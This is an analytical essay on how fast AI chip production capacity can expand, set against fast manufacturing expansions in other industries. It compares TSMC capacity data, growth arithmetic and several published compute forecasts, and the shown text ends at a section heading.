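# The fastest expansions of manufacturing capacity on record, and the limits they suggest for chip production

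## What capacity growth means and how it is measured

AI chips are processors that carry out the arithmetic behind AI systems. The world's ability to make them limits how much computing power AI developers can add each year, so forecasts of AI progress depend on estimates of how fast chip production can grow when demand surges. Some forecasters expect chip factories to expand at the modest pace of past decades, however much buyers offer to pay. Others base their forecasts on the much faster growth in AI chip output since 2023, and some think wartime-style mobilization or highly automated factories could bring faster growth than any so far.

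One way to check these views is to look at the fastest expansions in other industries, such as those of American munitions plants in the Second World War or Chinese solar panel makers in this century. The comparison is easy to get wrong because published growth figures often mix a factory's capacity, its production, its sales and the usefulness of what it makes, which can all grow at different rates in the same year.

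### How an AI chip is made

Making an AI chip takes four stages of work: logic wafers, memory, packaging and final assembly.

The processor itself comes from a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. AI processors need leading-edge logic, which here means processor chips made with the newest production processes, 7 nanometres and below. Fabs print the finest patterns on these chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A finished 12-inch wafer holds dozens of usable AI processors. Most such wafers come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes in the *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components that analysts often put TSMC's share of the world's advanced capacity at about 90%.

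Memory comes from different factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and stack it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. DRAM makers also use EUV machines, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

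Packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. If this step fails, both the processor and the memory are lost. Final assembly then adds the circuit board and power-delivery parts, at a cost Epoch AI estimates at about $250 to $800 per chip. Epoch AI's *FAQ* excludes servers, networking and cooling, which are added later, from the cost of a chip.

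Epoch AI assumes that logic wafers are complete 10, 12 or 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, depending on the page, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment. A new fab line that opens in one quarter therefore adds to chip sales in the next quarter at the earliest.

Every chip needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one, called the binding input, limits how many chips can be made. The binding input can change within a year. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM after that. Making more logic wafers while HBM is short only adds to the stock of processors that lack memory.

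### Capacity, output, sales and computing power

Capacity is the most that a set of factories can make in a month or a year with every line running, while output is what they actually make. Fab capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a fab can begin processing each month. TSMC's 2025 figures are a good example because they cover capacity, output and sales for the same factories. The company counts in 12-inch equivalents, converting smaller wafers to 12-inch ones.

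| TSMC | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, million wafers | 16–17 | 17–18 (+3%) | 17–18 (0%) |
| Wafers shipped, million | 12.9 | 15.0 (+16%) | 16–17 |
| Revenue, US$ billion | 90.1 | 122.4 (+36%) | not stated |

The 16% rise in shipments came mostly from lines that had stood idle during a slump, so it does not show how fast TSMC can expand. The capacity ranges and the 3% growth rate together imply that TSMC shipped about 77% of what it could have made in 2024 and about 87% in 2025. If the 2026 plan holds, shipments will rise again without new capacity, to above 90% of what TSMC could make. After that, little idle capacity will remain, and output will be able to grow only as fast as capacity does.

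Revenue grew even faster because TSMC earned more per wafer, about $8,200 in 2025 compared with $7,000 the year before (revenue divided by wafers). Processes of 7 nanometres and below rose from 69% to 74% of its wafer revenue. The growth rate also depends on the currency, since the same revenue grew 31.6% in Taiwan dollars and 35.9% in US dollars.

Total capacity can also grow slowly while one part of it grows fast. Using TSMC's reported revenue for its 3- and 5-nanometre processes and an assumed price per wafer, Epoch AI estimates that the company shipped about 2.2 million of these wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025. That is a rise of roughly 50% in a year when TSMC's total capacity grew by about 3%. The estimate measures output rather than capacity, and it assumes fixed prices, so the true growth was smaller if TSMC charged more per wafer in 2025. Epoch AI's counts of 3-nanometre wafers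 are also 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Errors of this kind are far too small to explain the gap between 3% and 50%. "Chip capacity" can mean all wafers, including those from mature lines making parts for cars, or only the wafers that could become AI processors, and the two can grow at very different rates.

Spending and revenue are also unreliable measures of capacity growth. Building the capacity for another 1,000 wafers a month costs much more for 2-nanometre chips than for 3-nanometre ones, according to the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. A chipmaker can therefore raise its investment budget by a large percentage and add only as much monthly wafer capacity as before. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August 2026, up 106% in a year. Revenue depends on how many chips the company sold, what it charged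 for them and how many were newer, more expensive kinds, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Computing power is an even less direct measure of factory capacity. A new design can do more arithmetic than its predecessor on the same area of silicon, so computing power can rise while the number of wafers stays flat. The number of chips can also fall while memory output rises. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, against 80 on the older H100, so if production switched from the H100 to the B300, memory makers could triple their HBM output and still supply enough for fewer chips than before. To add up chips of different strength, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, units of AI computing power equal to one H100.

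### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth over several years usually appears as a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage that would turn the first value into the last. For a quantity that goes from V₀ to Vₙ in n years, the rate g is

g = (Vₙ / V₀)^(1/n) − 1

The doubling time T, the number of years the quantity takes to double at that rate, is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the yearly rate become large ones after a few years:

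| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10.2 years | 1.4 times |
| 14% | 5.3 years | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 5.4 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32 times |

The growth rate depends on the choice of endpoints. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chip components by the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) rose from $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is compound growth of about 163% a year over 1.75 years. Summed by calendar year, the same estimates rise from $22.0 billion to $52.1 billion, or 137%. Both rates are valid, but a record based on the first and last months of a boom in one industry should not be compared with a record based on yearly totals in another. The same caution applies to capacity, which trade sources often report as of the end of December.

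### From wafers to computing power

The link between factories and AI computing power is a product of four factors:

yearly AI compute = total wafers × share going to AI × good chips per wafer × performance per chip

Yearly AI compute is the computing power of the chips made in a year, not of all the chips installed. Total wafers is the output of leading-edge logic wafers. Good chips per wafer, which follows from Epoch AI's formula for wafer use, is the number of chips that fit on a wafer, times the fraction that pass testing (typically 50% to 85% on advanced processes), times the fraction of those that survive packaging. If 60 chips fit, 70% pass and 97% of those survive, the wafer gives about 41 finished chips. Larger chips mean fewer per wafer but more performance from each, so forecasters often combine good chips per wafer and performance per chip into performance per wafer.

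Suppose fabs make one million leading-edge wafers in a year, 10% of them go to AI, and each AI wafer yields chips worth 30 H100-equivalents. AI compute made that year is then 3 million H100-equivalents. The next year, wafer output grows 15%, the AI share grows 50% to 15%, and performance per wafer grows 40% to 42 H100-equivalents. AI compute is then 1.15 million × 0.15 × 42, or about 7.2 million H100-equivalents, 2.4 times the previous year's total. At these rates, AI compute doubles in a little over nine months, while wafer output takes about five years to double.

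On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of multiplied factors add up, extra wafers account for only about a sixth of the growth in this example, and the rising AI share accounts for nearly half. That share cannot pass 100%. If it started at 10% and grew 1.5 times a year, it would reach that limit in under six years, and in practice its growth would slow sooner, because makers of phones and computers would bid to keep some wafers. With a constant AI share, growth in the example falls from 2.4 times a year to 1.6 times. If chip designs also stay the same, only the 15% annual growth from extra wafers remains.

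Records from other industries, such as solar panels or wartime aircraft, show how fast factories can multiply their output. They should be compared with growth in wafer output, or in packaging or HBM capacity where those limit chip production. Growth in AI compute is a poor comparison because it also includes gains from better designs and from taking wafers away from other customers.

AI's share of production should be measured against the same denominator as the wafer total, but sources use different ones. Epoch AI estimated that the four US designers used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre logic in 2025, and over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply. Its later *Methodology* puts the logic share nearer 10%, up from about 7% in 2024. That is only 2% to 3% of all the wafers TSMC shipped, including those made on old processes. TSMC's management said that AI accelerators brought in a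 "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to a transcript of its earnings call on the industry forum SemiWiki. The revenue share is larger because AI customers buy the most expensive wafers and also pay for packaging. A forecaster who started from the revenue share would greatly underestimate how much room AI has left to take over wafers.

Multiplying the four factors also assumes enough memory and packaging capacity for every good processor. If either falls short, it limits the number of finished chips, and the wafer factors give only the number of processors available for packaging.

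### What a past record can tell a forecaster

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. Someone who wants to know how long a new railway will take to build can study the engineering plans or look up how long earlier railways of that length took. The second method ignores most of what is special about the new railway, but it accounts for the delays and shortages that planners fail to foresee.

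The comparison class for chip production consists of industries that expanded very fast under strong demand, and the relevant figure is the fastest sustained growth among them. "Sustained" should mean at least three years, which takes four yearly values to measure. Shorter spells of growth can come from restarting idle lines, as at TSMC in 2025, or from switching existing factories to a new product, and both sources run out. Three years is also long enough that factories begun during the surge have to supply some of the growth. TSMC has finished construction of its second fab in Arizona and brought its schedule forward, but still expects high-volume production there only in the second half of 2027. A longer minimum would start to exclude useful cases, such as American war production. Even with a three-year minimum, the recent surge in AI chip packaging, if dated from the end of 2023, will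 only just qualify at the end of 2026.

A record rate shows that the rate is possible, at least for that product in those conditions. Whether a faster rate is possible has to be inferred. If nothing known in advance distinguished chip production from ten earlier expansions, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of growing faster than all of them. This is a useful starting estimate, and it means that the record is not an upper limit.

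Chips are not a random draw, though, and the past maximum could be too low or too high as a bound for them. It could be too low because many booms ended when buyers had enough. In those cases the record reflects demand, and the factories might have grown faster for longer with more orders. It could be too high because a forecaster who picks the highest rate on a list also picks the cases with the most favourable circumstances, such as a tiny starting point or a large stock of factories ready for conversion. The product may also have been easier to make. Unlike a solar panel, a leading-edge chip depends on a machine that only one company in the world can build.

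## The view that chip capacity grows slowly whatever the demand

Some people who work in the chip industry or study it expect capacity to grow at close to its past pace, however much AI developers offer to pay. For leading-edge logic, the trade association SEMI projects growth of about 14% a year. People who hold this view accept that demand is strong, but argue that even a chipmaker with unlimited money would have to wait for buildings, machines, working processes and trained staff.

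The question has become pressing because chips now limit AI developers more than electricity does. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that power for data centres was the most common constraint on developers in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production was taking its place in 2026.

### Why money might buy little speed

In April 2026 analysts asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, about Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factory. Wei answered that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full production. "No shortcuts," he added, according to the passage published by SemiWiki. At that pace, a company that ordered a new fab at the end of 2026 would reach full production between late 2029 and late 2031. If the company also has to develop a new production process, the whole sequence takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026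 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) pointed out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* that the wait also grows with the size of the order. Sanders had advised chip companies on their supply chains before he joined OpenAI. The two roughly estimate that a cloud company can get 1,000 AI chips in weeks or months, but that 100,000 take months to years because Nvidia has to negotiate for more of TSMC's capacity. Ten million would take three to five years because they would require new fabs. For a billion, the world would have to train more engineers and expand the companies that make chipmaking tools, as well as their suppliers. Companies can do much of this work at the same time, but they have to finish building some machines before they can use them to build others.

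People who hold this view point mainly to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in the pandemic, and could not get enough chips when buyers returned. As a result, they built about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older kinds, yet chipmakers still took about three years to catch up. The shortage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the $210 billion was the carmakers' loss. A chipmaker that built a new fab for them would have earned only the price of the chips, with no assurance that the orders would last.

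Yield, the share of chips that pass testing, also starts low on a new production line. Engineers raise it by running wafers, finding the causes of defects and adjusting the machines. A leading-edge wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Small trials also miss some faults that appear only at high volume. Raising the yield accounts for much of the one to two years that Wei allowed for the ramp.

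Specialist suppliers also limit how fast chip capacity can grow. ASML depends on other firms for parts of its EUV machines, such as precisely ground optics. A chipmaker can outbid a rival for the next machine, but the total supply of machines can't increase until ASML and its suppliers expand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that the wait for some other chipmaking tools had reached 24 to 30 months in late 2022.

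*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents these difficulties as a cost curve. It assumes that the extra cost of expanding quickly rises with the square of the pace for ordinary capital, and with the fourth power for computing capital, which includes fabs, lithography machines and data centres. Doubling the pace therefore multiplies the extra cost by 4 for ordinary capital and by 16 for computing capital. The fourth power is a judgement about how complex the supply chain is, and *GATE* gives the third to the fifth power as a reasonable range.

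The same model assumes that computing capital can grow by about 50% a year before the extra cost becomes significant. A forecaster can therefore accept that rushed expansion is very expensive and still expect growth well above 14%.

### Whether AI could speed up the factories

If buildings, machines and test wafers limit how fast chip capacity can grow, very capable AI might not speed it up much. An engineer who develops and deploys AI models in one of Samsung's American fabs estimates that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip capacity would grow 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years than it otherwise would.

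| | Growth per year now | Growth per year with such AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | falls from 10.2 to 8.0–8.6 years |
| Leading-edge chips | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | falls from 5.3 to 4.1–4.5 years |

He expects AI to help a great deal with some of the work. It could trace defects to their causes, search for better machine settings, design fabs, plan their construction and train technicians. Process and equipment engineers might do their desk work 100 to 1,000 times faster.

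Other steps would take about as long as they do now. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. ASML needs four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including installation. Some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months, and a wafer takes months to pass through the fab. Humanoid robots would not change his estimate, because leading-edge fabs already automate nearly everything except repairs.

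He says he would change his mind if software could predict yield accurately without test wafers, or if ASML's output rose to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. He gives its current output as 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. He would also reconsider if AI found a way to harden concrete in hours or a new way to print chips without EUV machines. He would give weight, too, to past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry.

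The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in his account of the bottlenecks, but he calls the 20% to 30% figure a guess and doesn't derive it from his list of steps. The figure also depends heavily on the short time span. If a fab takes two to three years to build, companies have already started nearly all the fabs that will open in that period. AI that arrived tomorrow could get more chips out of existing fabs and speed up the ramp of new ones, but it would come too late to affect how many fabs open. Over ten years, it could also affect the number of fabs.

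His own figures allow for a larger effect. Hardening the concrete, assembling and installing an EUV machine, testing the equipment and running one batch of wafers would take less than two years, even if done one after another. A new fab now takes three to five years to reach full output. Part of the difference is ordinary construction, and part is the repeated wafer runs that engineers need to raise the yield. AI cannot make a wafer run much shorter, but better analysis might reduce the number of runs. His conclusion depends more on the size of that reduction than on how long concrete takes to harden.

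*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* offers some historical support for his caution. The chip industry has for decades used its own improved products to design and make the next generation. It has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth has not kept accelerating. But computers automated only some of the industry's office work in those decades, so this record is a weak guide to what would happen if AI automated all of it.

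### Whether skilled people set the limit

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, that the main bottleneck is the supply of people with the necessary skills. They conclude that growth in manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to give the world more than 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) of cumulative computing by 2034. They think this limit makes some scenarios for very powerful AI in the next few years less likely, but that a significant expansion of chip production is plausible.

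The Samsung engineer disagrees about the shortage of workers. Entry-level technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks and fully qualified ones in about two years, so he expects higher spending to solve the shortage of technicians. Process engineers probably take longer to train, but he expects AI to do much of their work. If he is right, the limit that Negele and colleagues propose would rise as AI improves.

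Their ceiling is a total amount of computing, so a comparison with a growth rate takes some arithmetic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the ceiling equals

10³⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ H100-years

or about 30 trillion H100 chips running for a year. Suppose that future chips are 100 times as powerful, that each runs for five years and that 50 come from each wafer. Reaching the ceiling would then take about 1.3 billion wafers, more than 80 times the number of wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in 2025.

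Even if every leading-edge wafer went to AI, output would have to grow by more than 75% a year to make that many by 2034, starting from the 3.4 million 3- and 5-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC shipped in 2025. The calculation is rough, but even a severalfold error would leave the required rate far above 14%. The ceiling is therefore compatible with growth several times as fast as the Samsung engineer expects.

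### A forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, one of which was enough chip production.

To see how much production might grow, they extrapolated Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had risen about ninefold in five and a half years, or roughly 50% a year. If it kept that pace, which they called "blistering", it would reach $36 trillion a year in 2042. If revenue per wafer stayed the same, Nvidia would then need about 50 million wafers a year, 25 times the 2 million leading-edge wafers that the world made in 2022. That is growth of about 17% a year over 20 years. They wrote that this scenario "feels aggressive".

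They also estimated the odds that the industry could supply various numbers of AI wafers by the late 2030s. The growth rates start from their estimate that Nvidia was using roughly 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023.

| AI wafers per year | Growth per year over 15 years | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | 99% |
| 200,000 | 17% | 90% |
| 2 million | 36% | 50% |
| 20 million | 58% | 10% |
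| 200 million | 85% | 5% |

Nvidia's revenue has since grown far faster than the trend they extended. Its data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter when they wrote. In the quarter that ended in October 2026 it was $107.6 billion, according to Nvidia, up 110% in a year. At 50% growth a year, it would have been about $17 billion by then and would have reached $107.6 billion in about 2031.

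AI's use of wafers has also grown faster than their table projected. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers accounted for 12% of advanced logic in 2025. That share of TSMC's 3.4 million wafers is about 400,000, twice the number that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 90% chance of reaching by the late 2030s and about 20 times their starting figure. The starting figure covered only Nvidia, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but the other three designers cannot account for most of the 20-fold difference.

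These numbers do not show that their forecast for total wafer production was wrong, because AI chips grew mostly by taking over wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had foreseen this and estimated that Nvidia could increase its output about 100-fold this way, since it used only about 0.5% of leading-edge wafers. At a 12% share, the remaining room for such growth is about eightfold.

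Total output of leading-edge wafers has grown much more slowly than AI's share of it. They estimated world output in 2022 at about 2 million wafers, so TSMC's 3.4 million in 2025 implies growth of about 19% a year. That is slightly above the rate they called aggressive, although the two estimates use different methods and the later one includes a newer process.

### Whether anyone was paying for faster growth

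The main objection to all three works is that they extrapolate from years in which nobody paid for faster growth. Chipmakers built what they expected to sell, so a growth rate of 7% or 14% may only reflect those expectations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly conceded the point when they called the industry's planning forecasts "literally self-fulfilling". They also tried to allow for much higher demand for chips by including growth of 85% a year in their table, but they had no example of such demand in the chip industry on which to base the odds.

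TSMC's behaviour supports the reply. In the past it did not add capacity to a process once the process had reached its planned size, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It is now doing so for its 3-nanometre process, with new fabs due to start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. It is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work. In July 2026 it raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from about $41 billion in 2025, and told investors it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans.

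Those plans depend on how much risk the company will accept. When asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "also very nervous about it", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*. A fab that opens after demand collapses could lose its owner billions of dollars, so a chipmaker has reason to build less than its customers request.

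Customers have begun to take over some of that risk. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and reserve capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term memory contracts made up most of the latest increase. SK Hynix's customers have offered to go further by paying for its new production lines and EUV machines.

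Defenders of the slow view can answer that the money is already there and capacity has barely grown. TSMC plans no increase in its total capacity in 2026. Wei said in April that the company was bringing forward as much equipment as it could and that supply was still "very tight". But if a fab takes two to three years to build, one would also expect flat capacity in 2026 from a boom that companies took seriously only in 2024 or 2025. The fabs due in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of how much the extra money has sped up expansion.

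## The view that AI chip output can keep growing at recent rates

Other forecasters start from the recent record of AI chips instead of the long record of chip factories. The combined computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. These forecasters accept that new fabs take years to build, but they still expect installed computing power to more than double each year until late in this decade, because chipmakers can shift wafers from other products to AI chips and each generation of chips is better than the last.

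Most of these forecasts are for total installed chips, which can grow at a different rate from yearly output. Suppose output has multiplied by 2.25 each year for a long time and then stops growing. If no old chips are retired, the installed total will still rise by about 56% in the following year, because one year's output is large compared with everything made before it.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

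In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computing used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and almost 20 million H100-equivalents. One company could probably get no more than a fifth of the world's chips, so manufacturers would have to supply close to 100 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was that they could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training alone, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It expected electricity to run short before chips did.

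These totals were based on the assumption that output of AI processors would grow 30% to 100% a year. TSMC had forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. Epoch AI adjusted this for rising prices and got growth of about 35% a year in the number of chips. The same adjustment lowered AMD's forecast from 70% to about 60%. The top of the range came from packaging capacity, which had recently grown 30% to 100% a year.

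Epoch AI expected the supply of leading-edge wafers to grow much more slowly, at 5% to 20% a year. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's investment grew about 15% a year and its wafer capacity about 8%. If investment grew 50% a year, wafer capacity would grow 27% at the same ratio. TSMC's 2026 investment budget is about 50% above its 2025 spending, so the next few years will show whether the ratio holds at that speed. It may not, since each new production process costs more per wafer of capacity.

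The study also compared the fourfold growth in training compute with some of the fastest expansions of other technologies:

| Technology | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 2 times | 1980–1987 |
| Solar power installation | 1.5 times | 2001–2010 |
| Human genome sequencing | 3.3 times | 2008–2015 |

These figures are weak evidence of how fast factories can expand, because they measure phones in use, solar capacity installed and genomes read. Solar installation is the closest of the three to chip production, since someone had to make each panel. A laboratory can read more genomes by buying a faster machine, even if nobody builds another factory to make the machines. Training compute doesn't measure factory capacity either, because a developer can increase it by using more of its existing chips for longer.

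Dean (2025) wrote *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research. He expected total installed AI computing power to rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher chip output a factor of 1.65.

The second factor depends on packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to limit output until 2027. He assumed that manufacturers would double their capacity for both each year, faster than TSMC and SK Hynix had projected. He then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Wafers would not be a limit, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023.

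Dean also assumed that wafer capacity would grow about 15% a year. If AI chip output grows 1.65 times a year and wafer capacity 1.15 times, AI's share of wafers has to grow about 1.43 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra wafers account for about a sixth of the growth in AI compute, better chips for a little over a third, and AI's rising share of wafers for nearly half. By Epoch AI's estimates, that share grew at about the required rate from 2024 to 2025.

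The same division shows how long each forecast could hold before AI used every leading-edge wafer. The table starts from an AI share of 10% in 2025 and combines the low ends of Epoch AI's two ranges, then the high ends. Its last row assumes that the number of wafers keeps growing 15% a year after 2027.

| Forecast | AI chip output per year | Wafers per year | AI share per year (implied) | AI uses every wafer in about |
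|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2024, low end | 1.3 times | 1.05 times | 1.24 times | 2036 |
| Epoch AI 2024, high end | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.67 times | 2030 |
| Dean, to 2027 | 1.65 times | 1.15 times | 1.43 times | 2031 |
| Dean, after 2027 | 1.25 times | 1.15 times | 1.09 times | 2046 |

Dean expected the faster rate to end before AI had taken all the available capacity. He thought wafers would begin to run short after 2027 and that growth in chip output would then fall to about 1.25 times a year. With chips still improving at the old rate, AI compute would grow about 1.7 times a year. His wafer forecast is close to SEMI's 14% for leading-edge capacity, so the two camps disagree less about fabs than it appears from their headline numbers. They differ mainly over how much more of the existing fabs' output AI can take.

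Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, updated the 2024 study. It projects that installed AI computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year to 2030, but does not separate the growth due to more chips from the growth due to better ones. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, spending on chips would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, or roughly 17-fold in five years.

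The report projects that the largest training runs will grow much faster, four- to fivefold a year. They can outgrow the chip supply because each now uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If the largest run still takes as long as today's but grows a thousandfold by 2030, while installed capacity grows 64-fold, it will occupy about 40% of the world's AI chips. After that, training runs could not outgrow the supply for much longer.

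Growth since these forecasts has been at least as fast as projected. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. That is slower than the annual rate of 3.3 times for the whole period since 2022, but faster than the rates in *AI in 2030* and Dean's forecast.

Individual developers' plans are a poor guide to the industry's growth because a developer can also grow by taking chips from others. OpenAI's forecast for its data centres implies that they will grow about 2.5 times a year from 2025 to 2027, after growing three times a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4 times a year, with a factor of 1.5 coming from its rising share of the world's chips.

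### Forecasts published in 2026

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about AI and Europe, builds on the AI Futures Project's work but expects slower growth. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI data centres would use 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Compute Forecast* expects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, because it forecasts that chipmakers will not have enough EUV machines. It expects growth in the installed total to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031.

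On this path, chip output would stop growing before the end of the decade. If growth slows by the same proportion each year, the world adds about 36 gigawatts in 2026, 60 in 2027, 83 in 2028, 92 in 2029 and 75 in 2030. Output could still rise in 2030 if many of that year's chips replaced old ones. Computing power would also grow somewhat faster than gigawatts, because in Dean's figures the power needed per H100-equivalent falls by about a fifth each year. At that rate, 65% annual growth in gigawatts would mean computing power roughly doubling each year.

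Enverus, an energy analytics company, published a lower forecast in June 2026. It expects yearly production of AI chips to rise from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. That is growth of about 54% a year, or 47% to 62% across the range.

If output grew at a steady 54% a year, all the AI chips made from 2023 to 2030 would use about 70 gigawatts, less than a fifth of Europe 2031's total. Part of the gap could come from what each forecast counts. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the power use of an H100 at 700 watts for the chip alone and 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling. If Enverus counted only the chips, adding the rest would raise its total to about 170 gigawatts, still less than half of Europe 2031's. It would also start lower, with about 14 gigawatts by the end of 2025 against Europe 2031's 30.

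The two forecasts also differ on how much of the world's EUV capacity AI will use. Europe 2031 calculates that about 700 machines in 2031 could physically support 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips made from 2026 onwards. Its forecast of 370 gigawatts fits if half of that capacity goes to AI, a share it calls a conservative limit. Enverus puts AI's share at 20% to 25% in 2025 and expects only about 30% by 2030, with most of the growth coming from added machines. At 30%, Europe 2031's calculation would allow only about 235 to 260 gigawatts.

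The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple over its projection period, and says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It says growth could be faster after 2030 if companies invest in removing shortages of chips and energy equipment.

### What faster expansion costs

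If AI's share of wafers cannot rise much further, growth will depend on how much it costs to build factories faster. *GATE*, the economic model with the fourth-power cost curve, gives a formula for this. Let x be the computing power added in a year as a fraction of what is already installed. The cost C of adding it is

C = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a)

where C is a multiple of what the whole installed stock would cost at normal prices. The exponent χ is 4 for computing capital, and a is a timescale of 2 years. When x is small, C is almost equal to x, so buyers pay close to the normal price.

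If the world adds new computing power equal to half of what is already installed in a year, a·x is 1 and C is (2⁴ − 1) / 8, or 1.875. The same chips would have cost 0.5 at normal prices, so buyers pay 3.75 times the normal price on average. If the world adds 100% instead, C is (3⁴ − 1) / 8, or 10. Buyers then spend 5.3 times as much for twice as much new computing power, and pay ten times the normal price on average.

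The extra cost above the normal price rises 6.5-fold in this example. The increase would approach the 16-fold of a pure fourth-power rule only at much higher speeds. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. Doubling the pace would cost 2.7 times as much with an exponent of 2, which *GATE* uses for ordinary capital. For computing capital, *GATE* uses a range of 3 to 5, and doubling the pace would cost 3.7 times as much at 3 and 7.8 times as much at 5.

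The two-year timescale comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper for a Georgetown University research centre. VerWey used industry data on 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654, while the Americas took 736. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

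The 682-day figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of how long new capacity takes. It excludes planning and permits beforehand and the ramp to full output afterwards. But VerWey also left out extensions to existing fabs, which are common at TSMC and Samsung and probably take less time. *GATE* applies the timescale to all computing capital, including data centres, although the sample contains only fabs.

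Recent experience suggests that the curve is too steep for AI's growth so far. To grow 2.3 times a year and replace worn-out chips, the world has to add computing power at a rate slightly above 100% of the installed stock. Under the formula, buyers would then pay more than ten times the normal price, which *GATE* bases on about $30,000 for an H100. They have actually paid far less, and computing power per dollar has kept improving. The formula treats all added computing power alike, but much of the recent growth came from better designs and from AI's rising share of wafers, neither of which requires a new fab. The formula may describe costs better once that share stops rising.

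### Whether lead times grow with the scale of the investment

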